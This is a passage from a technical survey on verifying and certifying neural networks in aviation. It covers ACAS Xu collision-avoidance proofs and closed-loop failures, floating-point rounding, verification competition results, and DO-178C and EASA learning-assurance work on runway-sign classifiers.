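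Much of the gain comes from a different method running on graphics processors. The leading tools compute bounds layer by layer, much like the hand proof for the two-neuron network above, and divide the problem when the bounds are too loose. In that example, the bounds for x from −1 to 1 allow y to reach 2. If the tool cuts the range at zero, the bounds for each half show that y is at most 1. A graphics processor can handle many such pieces in parallel, and with only five inputs, the tool has few choices of which range to cut. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that computes bounds but never divides the problem, still answered 92 of the 186 questions.

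Engineers can also run such checks in MATLAB, the engineering software from MathWorks, using two of the entrants, CORA and NNV. CORA answered 184 questions and NNV answered 177. Both can also analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls.

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark, but only because its networks are small. The best tool answered 38 of 60 hard questions about image classifiers. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. The competition includes a program that rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, into equivalent ones whose properties are harder to prove. A developer could therefore find it harder to produce evidence for one network than for another that behaves identically.

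A developer who submits such a proof also has to show that the tool is trustworthy. In avionics rules, this is called tool qualification, and it means the tool has been approved so that engineers can rely on its output without checking everything again. The competition results give a rough idea of how often the tools go wrong. On the ACAS Xu questions, the organisers penalised one tool for a single answer, another for three and a third for 46. The developer of the tool with 46 penalties blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The three tools with perfect scores had no penalties. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall and is largely machine-written. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

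A wrong counterexample does little harm, because anyone can detect the error by running the network on it. A wrong proof is much more dangerous and much harder to notice. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. A long-term goal of theirs is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. That would help with certification, since a small checker should be easier to qualify than a large solver that runs on a graphics processor.

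### Proofs about numbers that computers round

Even a solver without bugs may prove something about a slightly different network from the one running on the aircraft, because proofs usually treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers. Computers store most of them in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can change which advisory a collision-avoidance network picks, because it picks the one with the best score and two scores may be almost equal.

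The Reluplex solver also rounds, since it uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of a certain kind, it measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness, the property that a solver never reports a proof of something false.

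Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can make a solver's proofs about a network wrong. They took a trained network and a solver meant to give a definite, correct answer to every question, and developed an efficient way to find inputs that contradicted the solver's proofs of robustness. They also constructed networks whose structure and weights made another type of solver give wrong results. They concluded that a solver must model the rounding exactly or allow for the worst case, both in its own calculations and in the network's.

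Some verification tools aim to be sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound in this sense when it runs on a CPU. They ran it on a CPU in the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 they chose a machine with a GPU, but their description does not cover running PyRAT on a GPU.

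The same problem has arisen in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the input limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network.

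This matters for certification because approval covers a particular program on a particular computer. One remedy is to prove a stronger property than necessary, for example that a score stays below 1,499 when the limit is 1,500. The margin must exceed the combined rounding error of the solver and the aircraft's computer, so someone has to establish how large that error can be. That should be feasible for networks this small. The remedy is harder to apply when a property depends on which of two nearly equal scores is better, because there may be no margin.

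### Rounding the inputs and trying them all

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposes avoiding the problem for ACAS Xu by adding a step in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run it on each one and check the output, without using a solver to analyze the neurons. If the check uses the same code and arithmetic as the aircraft, the results already include the rounding errors in that arithmetic.

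Checking all 45 networks on the table's own grid would involve 120 million cases in total. Julian and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds for one run of their large network on a modern computer, and the small networks need about a fiftieth of that time. At this speed, a single computer would get through the entire grid in about 25 minutes.

With this change, the controller behaves exactly like a lookup table whose entries the network calculates on demand. That removes much of what makes a network hard to certify. The original table can supply the correct answers that exhaustive input testing needs. A developer could list every grid point where the network and the table disagree, and engineers could accept or correct each deviation. This list would be complete, unlike any set of simulated encounters. If the 45 networks disagree with the table about as often as the single large network did,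 the list would have a couple of million entries, and engineers would need a rule for judging them in groups.

Rounding the inputs brings back the nearest-neighbour lookup of the original table and removes the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues credited for the network's better results in some encounters. Jia and Rinard point out that simulations had already shown nearest-neighbour lookup to be accurate enough for ACAS. A developer who rounds the inputs gives up a possible gain in performance but keeps the saving in memory, which was the reason for using the network.

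Enumeration works only with few inputs. With 100 grid values each, five inputs give 10 billion combinations, and ten inputs give 10²⁰, which would take tens of millions of years to check at the same speed. A camera image has thousands of inputs. Enumeration also checks only single decisions (open loop). It shows which advisory the network gives at each grid point, but not where the aircraft ends up after following a series of advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea to the closed loop of network and aircraft by rounding the positions and speeds of the aircraft and working backwards from collisions.

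## Whether the verified ACAS Xu networks keep aircraft apart

Katz and colleagues' ten properties and Jia and Rinard's grid check concern one advisory at a time. ACAS Xu has to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An encounter often lasts a minute or more, and the system issues a new advisory every second, so the outcome depends on the whole series of advisories.

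### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Suppose an aircraft flying at 600 feet per second meets an intruder head-on, and engineers have proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in such an encounter. (Property 3 is a rule of this kind, but its formal version covers only aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more, 1,500 to 1,800 feet from the intruder.) The network would still satisfy the rule if it advised "strong left" and "strong right" in alternate seconds. The aircraft would then weave, never more than 3 degrees off its original heading, and after 20 seconds it would be about 310 feet to the side of its old path, still within the 500-foot limit. A steady strong left turn would have taken it about 5,700 feet to the side.

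The system favours its previous advisory, which discourages weaving. But that advisory also helps select which of the 45 networks runs next, so a wrong advisory changes which network makes the next decision. A proof about the first network does not cover the second. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, the system can switch among five networks. When their altitudes are converging, it also moves through the networks for different times remaining until they lose vertical separation.

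Small errors also grow over an encounter. One second of a weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees. At 1,000 feet per second, that change moves the aircraft about 1,570 feet off its original path over the next minute, about three times the distance within which a pass counts as a near-collision.

Sixty successive choices among five advisories allow about 9 × 10⁴¹ sequences, too many to check one by one. Closed-loop verification instead follows whole regions of aircraft positions through time, using a model of how they move.

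### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent near-collisions at all the speeds and angles in their training range. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft using the networks turns exactly as advised and without delay, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, but a real system should at least be safe under these. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the networks are not yet active. The aircraft using the networks can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

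Like Jia and Rinard, they added a rounding step, but they rounded the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft. Software then uses the rounded values to calculate the distances and angles that the networks take as inputs. This helps because, at a fixed turn rate, one second of flight is a linear transformation of positions and velocities, which a computer can reverse exactly.

They searched backwards because collisions are a small target. The 500-foot circle around the intruder is less than one fourteen-thousandth of the area in which the networks are active. The search has four steps:

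1. Divide all collision states into cells. Bak and Tran began with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With five possible last advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this gave 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 cells.
2. Take one cell, for example one that the aircraft entered during a weak right turn, and calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
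3. Split that region along the rounding grid. For each piece, and for each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the network once. Keep the piece only if the network outputs "weak right".
4. Repeat from step 2 with the pieces that are left. If none are left, no encounter can end in the original cell. If a piece lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

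The rounded controller may fail where the original would not, so when Bak and Tran found an encounter where it failed, they replayed it with the unrounded networks. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay, they halved one of the step sizes and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually either proves the rounded controller safe or finds a real failure of the original. A safety proof for the rounded controller does not apply to the original networks, so a developer who wants to rely on the proof has to build the rounding into the aircraft.

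### Encounters in which the networks fail

Bak and Tran's attempt to prove safety failed, usually in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replays. Their paper describes four encounters in detail.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Distance at the near-collision (ft) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the turn does not take the aircraft far enough away |
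| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft into its path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The aircraft converge in altitude, and the system keeps advising right turns until the end |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 | After more than two minutes, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" |

The second encounter is the most worrying. Based on their initial positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. The system first advised "clear of conflict", then began a right turn when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away. Nearly a minute later, they were 254 feet apart. Developers usually judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it in a large set of simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause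 collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

The suggested remedy for the first encounter is to extend the system's range so that it can turn earlier. The direction of the turn seems to matter at least as much. Based on the geometry of the recorded flight, a strong left turn at the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 5,000 feet apart.

The advice in the fourth encounter probably switched for a numerical reason. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. The advice switched exactly when the intruder, directly behind the aircraft, drifted from one side to the other, which made the angle jump from one end of this range to the other although the situation had hardly changed.

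Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the speeds they considered. They proved that the rounded controller is safe when its own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, roughly the speed of sound at an airliner's cruising altitude, so the proof applies to hardly any unmanned aircraft. The model also checks the distance only once a second, and in that time two such aircraft can get closer by more than twice the width of the danger circle. Bak and Tran mention a way to extend the method to continuous time but did not carry it out. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found the third failure in the table, and when they limited the intruder's speed instead, they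 found the fourth.

Such failures are rare in random tests. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, with speeds and angles drawn evenly from the whole range, about 11 in a million ended in a near-collision. With converging altitudes, the rate was about one in 20 million. Random testing also missed the more extreme cases. At equal altitude, the fastest aircraft it found in a near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one flying at 882. These are not accident rates, because speeds and angles in real traffic are not evenly distributed.

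In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In random encounters at equal altitude, 8 in a million ended in a near-collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 in a million when it held a constant turn, depending on the turn. These intruders did not pursue the aircraft. The system would clearly be unsafe against a faster intruder that turned towards the aircraft at every step. Sheikhi and Bak thought that verification tools could not yet handle the full problem for the unrounded networks, even with an intruder that flies straight.

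### Proofs for narrower sets of encounters

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, including Bak and Tran, had already obtained proofs of safety for far fewer situations. Their paper, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, examined ten encounters, including a head-on approach, two tail chases and several crossings from the side. They fixed the speeds and headings in each encounter and left only the aircraft's starting position uncertain.

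The researchers worked forwards in time with star sets. A star set describes a region by a centre point, a few directions, and linear limits on how far the region extends in them. A computer can apply a network's weighted sums to such a set without approximation. If the network could give different advisories for different parts of the set, the computer splits the set and follows each part separately. One of the two tools, NNV, generally handled an uncertainty of 100 feet in each direction, but in one tail chase it ran out of memory unless the researchers limited the uncertainty to one direction. The other tool, nnenum, handled 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other.

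Both tools showed that the aircraft stay apart in all ten encounters. This is consistent with the failures Bak and Tran found, because ten starting regions with fixed speeds cover very little of the operating range. The study also used only the five networks for aircraft at equal altitude and assumed a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues covered all positions and headings, but only one pair of speeds. They trained 50 networks from an early prototype of the table for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. The networks take up 792 kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the table, and choose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of situations. Their position inputs are the intruder's distances ahead and to the side, which don't have the jump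 at 180 degrees that seems to have caused Bak and Tran's fourth failure.

Irfan and colleagues first tested the networks one output at a time. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into blocks, sampled about 1% of the blocks, and measured the share of each block's volume in which the network gives that advisory. The median over 45 networks was 99.66%, but one network reached only 67%. Every network gave some inputs a different advisory from the surrounding table entries.

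They then analysed complete encounters in which the aircraft flies at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. Their program divides the possible positions and headings into cells and uses a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. It then marks every cell that the aircraft could reach a second later. It also marks some cells that the aircraft could not reach, so a result of "unsafe" may be a false alarm, but a result of "safe" is reliable. The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million the program proved that the two aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. The networks thus kept the aircraft apart even though some single outputs were flawed, the reverse of the weaving example, in which every single output was acceptable.

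Bak and Tran tried their backward search on a similar problem that had taken an earlier forward analysis 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds but larger networks, the search took 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. Much of the speedup comes from the rounding step.

### The table under the same scrutiny

Bak and Tran did not test the lookup table, so their results cannot show whether the failures came from compressing the table into networks or were already in the table. Irfan and colleagues also analyzed the prototype table for small drones. For aircraft converging in altitude with no error in their turn rates, they could guarantee a separation of only 781 feet with the table, compared with 1,000 feet with the networks. When they allowed small errors in both aircraft's turn rates, they obtained the following guarantees for aircraft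 that begin at the same altitude:

| Possible error in the turn rates (degrees per second) | Table (ft) | Networks (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5 | 460 | 820 |

At an error of 0.4 degrees per second, the guarantee for the table falls below the required 500 feet. These figures are the smallest distances the method could not rule out, rather than observed distances, so the table's lower figures may partly reflect looser calculation. But they show that the table is no easier to prove safe than the networks. An engineer can read each entry in the table but can't tell from the entries what happens over 60 consecutive lookups.

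A different kind of proof has exposed questionable advice in a real ACAS X table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the version for large aircraft, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Their model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion, here the flight of the aircraft, with separate decisions, here the advisories. They worked out the geometric configurations in which each advisory is safe and proved the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

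A simplified case with invented numbers shows what such a safe region looks like. Two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the system advises one of them to climb at w = 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). If the pilot accelerates upwards at a = 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches that rate, it has gained

h = wt − w²/(2a) = 25t − 39 feet

after t seconds, once it has reached the full rate. It needs more than 100 feet, so t must be more than about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, the advice is safe as long as they are more than about 4,950 feet apart. The formula works for any speed and any distance, so there is no need for a grid.

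The researchers compared their safe regions with the advice of the ACAS X version then in development and found cases where the two conflicted. An advisory outside its safe region doesn't make a collision certain, because the system may still correct it a few seconds later. A longer version of the paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore extends the proof to account for later advisories. The work was part of the development of ACAS X, so the developers could use its findings. It covered vertical advice, so it doesn't show whether the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu are safe.

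Safe regions can also make it sufficient to check a network's outputs one at a time, using a control envelope. An envelope specifies the permitted actions in each situation and comes with a proof that a controller that always picks a permitted action stays safe indefinitely. The ten properties of Katz and colleagues don't guarantee this because nobody chose them to ensure that each good decision leaves another one available. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer prove that a neural network's outputs stay within such an envelope, which implies safety over unlimited time. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extends the method to bounded disturbances and to networks that run in fixed-point arithmetic, which also addresses the rounding problem described earlier. The test cases include an aeronautics example. Someone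 still has to find an envelope and prove it safe, which requires a model of the other aircraft's behaviour.

### Using the network only where it agrees with the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) treats the table as the definition of correct behaviour. It proposes using networks only where they provably match the table, and keeping the relevant part of the table everywhere else.

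Before the flight, a computer divides the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. For each box it calculates which advisories the network can give anywhere inside and which the table gives. The network passes if

advisories of the network ⊆ advisories of the table.

A fast tool that computes bounds handles most boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, take two to three days for the rest. The boxes that fail go into a list. In flight, a small conventional program checks whether the current situation lies in a listed box. If it does, the system uses the stored extract of the table instead of the network.

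The networks reduce the memory needed from 4 gigabytes for the tables to 3 megabytes, according to Pagetti (2023), who worked on the design. The list of failed boxes adds 974 kilobytes for the published networks, which at 24 bytes per box means that about 13% of the boxes failed. For networks that the team trained itself, the list needed only about 4 kilobytes. The team deliberately let these networks overfit, that is, reproduce the training examples as closely as possible. Engineers normally avoid overfitting because it harms performance on new data, but the purpose here was to copy the table.

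These figures apply to one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes to check. Damour and colleagues consider these speeds the worst case most of the time, since the advice changes little if an aircraft flies more slowly. But the figures don't cover an intruder at 1,100 feet per second, the speed in two of Bak and Tran's failures. Covering all speeds would require checking 36.8 million boxes. If the same share failed, the list for the published networks would grow to nearly 200 megabytes, more than the 120 megabytes Julian and colleagues considered practical. The list for Damour and colleagues' own networks would stay below one megabyte.

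The design removes the objection that nobody knows what the network does between tested points, but whole encounters still need to be examined. In about 13% of the boxes, the table gives more than one advisory and the network may output any of them, so the sequence of advisories can still differ from the table's. The team planned simulations and a closed-loop analysis to address this. If the table itself gives dangerous advice somewhere, the hybrid controller will follow it.

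The team presents the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and records possible objections. The case has 120 elements and follows the objectives of ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems. One of its claims is that the developers have identified every situation in which the network is unreliable and dealt with each one. The proofs for the boxes are evidence that they have identified these situations, and the switch to the table is evidence that they have dealt with them. The team also records the objection that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to show that the new system is acceptable. The planned simulations are partly an answer to this objection.

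In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau and colleagues turned this approach into reusable argument patterns and applied them to ACAS Xu. They wrote the patterns for the machine learning standard that the SAE and EUROCAE committee was still drafting. They warn that the patterns are their own reading of a draft and may have to change with the final text.

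In a presentation in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022) explains that the group chose ACAS Xu as the "simplest situation" because there is a "golden truth" to check the network against. A developer who trains a network to recognise runways has no complete table of correct answers, so could not make the same argument.

### What the standards contain

The industry standardised the ACAS Xu lookup tables. RTCA (2020) published the performance standard, DO-386, on 17 December 2020, and EUROCAE issued its counterpart, ED-275, four days later. *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes the algorithms for tracking other aircraft and choosing advisories. Its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, lists one module for climbs and descents and another for turns, and refers readers to a separate document for how the lookup tables are optimised. Damour and colleagues also treat the tables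 as part of the standard, which is why they can use them as requirements.

Similarly, engineers had already flight-tested the table version of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, when Irfan and colleagues wrote that there were plans to flight-test the neural version. They direct readers to the standards organisations RTCA and ASTM for the official table. RTCA later published the standard for this system as DO-396, and EUROCAE's *European Industry Position Report on RTCA SC-147 ACAS sXu* (2024) assesses whether operators could use it in the European Union.

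The 45 ACAS Xu networks are research prototypes and a benchmark for verification tools, not part of the system standardised in DO-386. They imitate a table from an early prototype, so neither the proofs about them nor the failures that Bak and Tran found are evidence about the standardised system. To fly a neural version, a manufacturer would have to train new networks on the standard's own tables and repeat the analysis. It would also need a regulator to accept a neural network at the assurance level that collision avoidance requires.

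## Neural networks taken through avionics approval at low criticality

Aviation regulators have started with neural networks whose errors can do little harm. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, agreed with the FAA on how to certify a small network that advises pilots on cruising altitude. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center took a hypothetical runway-sign reader through the DO-178C objectives, first at Level D and then at Level C. The rules that regulators and industry are now drafting go no higher than Level C.

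### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins developed Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The usual algorithm takes a lot of computation, and Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at Level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel discussion in which Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said that the function offered pilots nothing new and that Collins picked it to test the certification path. The process took more than a year of work with the FAA.

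As with ACAS Xu, the original algorithm gave engineers a reference for the right answer, so they could in principle check the network's output against it for any flight condition.

The FAA handled the application through an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a certification question that existing guidance does not answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the steps. Collins first submitted a white paper that covered three things:

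- the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
- test results on whether the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the accuracy figures that the FAA accepted or the number of test cases behind them, so another developer could follow the outline of the evidence but could not tell how much would be enough.

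The FAA would not let Collins apply a lower standard of assurance to the network merely because it was a component of a larger piece of software. This made little difference at Level D, where nobody has to examine a program's internal design. The same refusal would be a serious obstacle at higher levels, where developers may want to put a network inside a larger system and claim that the rest of the system makes up for it.

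An issue paper settles how to show compliance, but equipment containing the function still needs its own approval. Ford said that Collins had proved certification "could be done". Neither Ford's remarks nor the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues mentions an aircraft using the function in service. The case is therefore evidence that the FAA will agree to a way of showing compliance for such a network, but it provides no operating record.

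### Reading runway signs at Level D

The Munich and NASA researchers Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel published far more detail, because their system is hypothetical and they had no trade secrets to protect. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes a system that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. YOLOv2, a widely used object-detection network, draws a box around each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red) or information (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the lettering inside the box.

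The same network needs a different assurance level depending on what the aircraft does with the result. If the system only reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it, a failure has minor effects and Level D is enough. If it warns the crew of a "do not enter" sign and then brakes, the researchers put it at Level C. If it steers an aircraft with no pilot, it needs Level B or A.

They began with written requirements, choosing the numbers arbitrarily. For example, the system has to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away and detect at least 95% of signs correctly. They then wrote more specific requirements for the network, such as processing an image of 128 by 128 pixels within 100 milliseconds.

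No public collection of airport sign images existed, so the researchers used the flight simulator FlightGear to generate images of signs at four American airports, in varying weather and at different times of day. They kept 500, using 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

DO-178C has 11 development and verification objectives that matter here at Level D. The researchers went through them one by one:

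| Objective | How the researchers dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Written requirements for the network, together with the training images |
| Report derived requirements to the safety engineers | Treated every requirement as derived, since no aircraft project stood behind the study; no formal safety assessment |
| Develop a software architecture | Left out: the network is a single component |
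| Produce the executable code and load it on the aircraft's computer | Left out as conventional work |
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | The same written requirements serve as both; reviewers checked the training images against them |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Reviewers checked the text and the images |
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | Automatic for the text; reviewers traced the images |
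| The code complies with the requirements | Tests on ordinary images, run on a PC |
| The code is robust | Tests on abnormal images, run on a PC |
| The code is compatible with the aircraft's computer | Left out as conventional work |
| Tests cover all high-level requirements | Test images sorted into folders named after the requirements, which reviewers checked |

The most unusual step is to count the training images as requirements. This gives reviewers something to inspect in place of the missing "shall" statements. They can look at all 275 training images, whereas they could only sample a data set of millions. Even a full review of the images does not show what the network learned from them.

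In the tests, a detection counted as correct if the class was right and the network's box overlapped the true one by more than half. The researchers called their measure precision, but defined it as the share of actual signs that the network detected correctly, so false detections did not lower the score on ordinary images. False detections did count in the robustness tests, which included objects with lettering that were not signs. But in poor light or poor visibility, the network passed if it reported nothing. A network that never reported anything would pass every robustness test. These pass criteria are acceptable for a convenience function, since the pilot can still read the sign, but much less so for a system that is supposed to brake.

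At first the network did worse on the test images than on the tuning images. The researchers traced the failures to conditions with too few training images and to errors in the labels, corrected both, and repeated training and testing until the score was high enough. The final score on the simulated and real test images combined was above 99%. Repairing a network this way is sensible, but it makes the final score weaker evidence, because after several rounds the developers have fitted the network to the test set as well.

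Fifty real frames are also too few to confirm the 95% requirement. If a network detects n signs without a miss, and the signs are a random sample of those it will encounter in use, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 50 signs, this limit is about 6%, above the 5% the requirement allows. Supporting a miss rate of 0.1% would require about 3,000 signs without a miss. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not carry out full-scale testing. Their study supports the narrower conclusion that none of the Level D objectives is impossible for a network of this kind.

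### Two networks and a monitor at Level C

At Level C, the problems with traceability and structural coverage come into play. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, got around them by changing the system. They added a second network, built to be as different as possible from the first:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
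| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One person | Another person |

A small conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two results. If the networks assign a sign to different classes, or if their boxes are too far apart, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that with this redundancy, each network needs to meet only Level D for the whole system to reach Level C.

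They then examined 23 further objectives that apply at Level C. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final code, and justified 5 by the architecture. Their detailed table claims the architecture as the justification for only four:

- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
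- statement coverage of the code

The fifth, an analysis of how the software's components depend on one another, is conventional work that they left out. The four in the list are the objectives that make neural networks hard to certify. The second network is meant to limit the harm from errors that meeting these objectives might have prevented, but it does not help to meet them.

Whether it does so depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. Suppose each misclassifies 1 sign in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 signs. If fog, glare or worn paint caused half of each network's errors and always misled both, they would be wrong together about once in 200 signs. There are only two classes, so two wrong answers agree, and the monitor could not catch these cases if the boxes also matched. The researchers measured how well the two networks'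 boxes matched, but did not report how often both networks failed on the same sign.

The monitor's tolerance is generous. It divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts any value above 0.32. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 20 pixels score 20/60 = 0.33 and pass. The researchers chose the threshold so that the system would give a valid answer more than 95% of the time, not to keep dangerous errors below some limit. The system may still give no valid answer for up to one sign in 20. If that happens at a "do not enter" sign, where the system should brake, the crew has to notice the sign unaided.

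Both networks can also have the same gap because of their requirements. For the Level C version, the researchers wrote explicit requirements for the data, tagged each image with the conditions it shows, and used a tool to chart how well the images cover the requirements. This restores traceability in a new form, from requirements to data. But the listed distances run only from 10 to 16 metres, while the system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. A data set could meet every data requirement without any images from beyond 16 metres, and two teams working from the same list would both miss the omission.

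### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses learning assurance to address the objectives that networks cannot meet. Learning assurance is all the planned work by which developers show that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerate disturbances. According to the mapping in *Runway Sign Classifier*, the 2023 version of EASA's guidance has no counterpart to any of the four objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues justified by architecture, and EASA asks for other evidence instead.

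Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. Learning assurance adds another V for the learned component, which makes a W. In outline, the work runs as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, check that the data are accurate and represent that domain, and separate training data from test data.
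3. They choose a type of network and train it.
4. They test the trained network on independent data. This is the middle peak of the W, and it comes before anyone has written the software for the aircraft.
5. They convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the software and then the whole system against the original requirements.

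Every step in the chain depends on how the operating conditions are defined. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to learning assurance. The missing distances in the runway-sign data are an example of what can go wrong at this stage.

EASA's objectives go beyond good record-keeping. One of them calls for a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs, and 50 test frames are not enough to establish one. EASA also expects developers to be able to explain a network's behaviour to engineers and users as far as the application requires. It does not require a design that people can read in full, but Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it expects additional safety measures where full insight into the model's logic is not possible.

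For now, EASA does not accept learned components that include any item at Level A or B. It also requires offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples before installation and then freeze it. The agency cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted techniques, and intends to revisit the limits as techniques improve.

Much like the FAA in the Collins case, EASA does not allow a learned component a lower assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. The two-network sign reader needs such a reduction, from Level C to Level D. Its designers have a better argument for one, because the system includes a second network and a monitor. No authority has ruled on that argument, because nobody has submitted the system for approval.

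### Draft rules that stop at Level C

The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International that wrote the Statement of Concerns is turning these ideas into an industry standard, with the same text designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The standard is meant to give developers one method for machine learning that both the FAA and EASA accept, as DO-178C does for software. It adds a layer between the system guidelines and DO-178C without replacing either.

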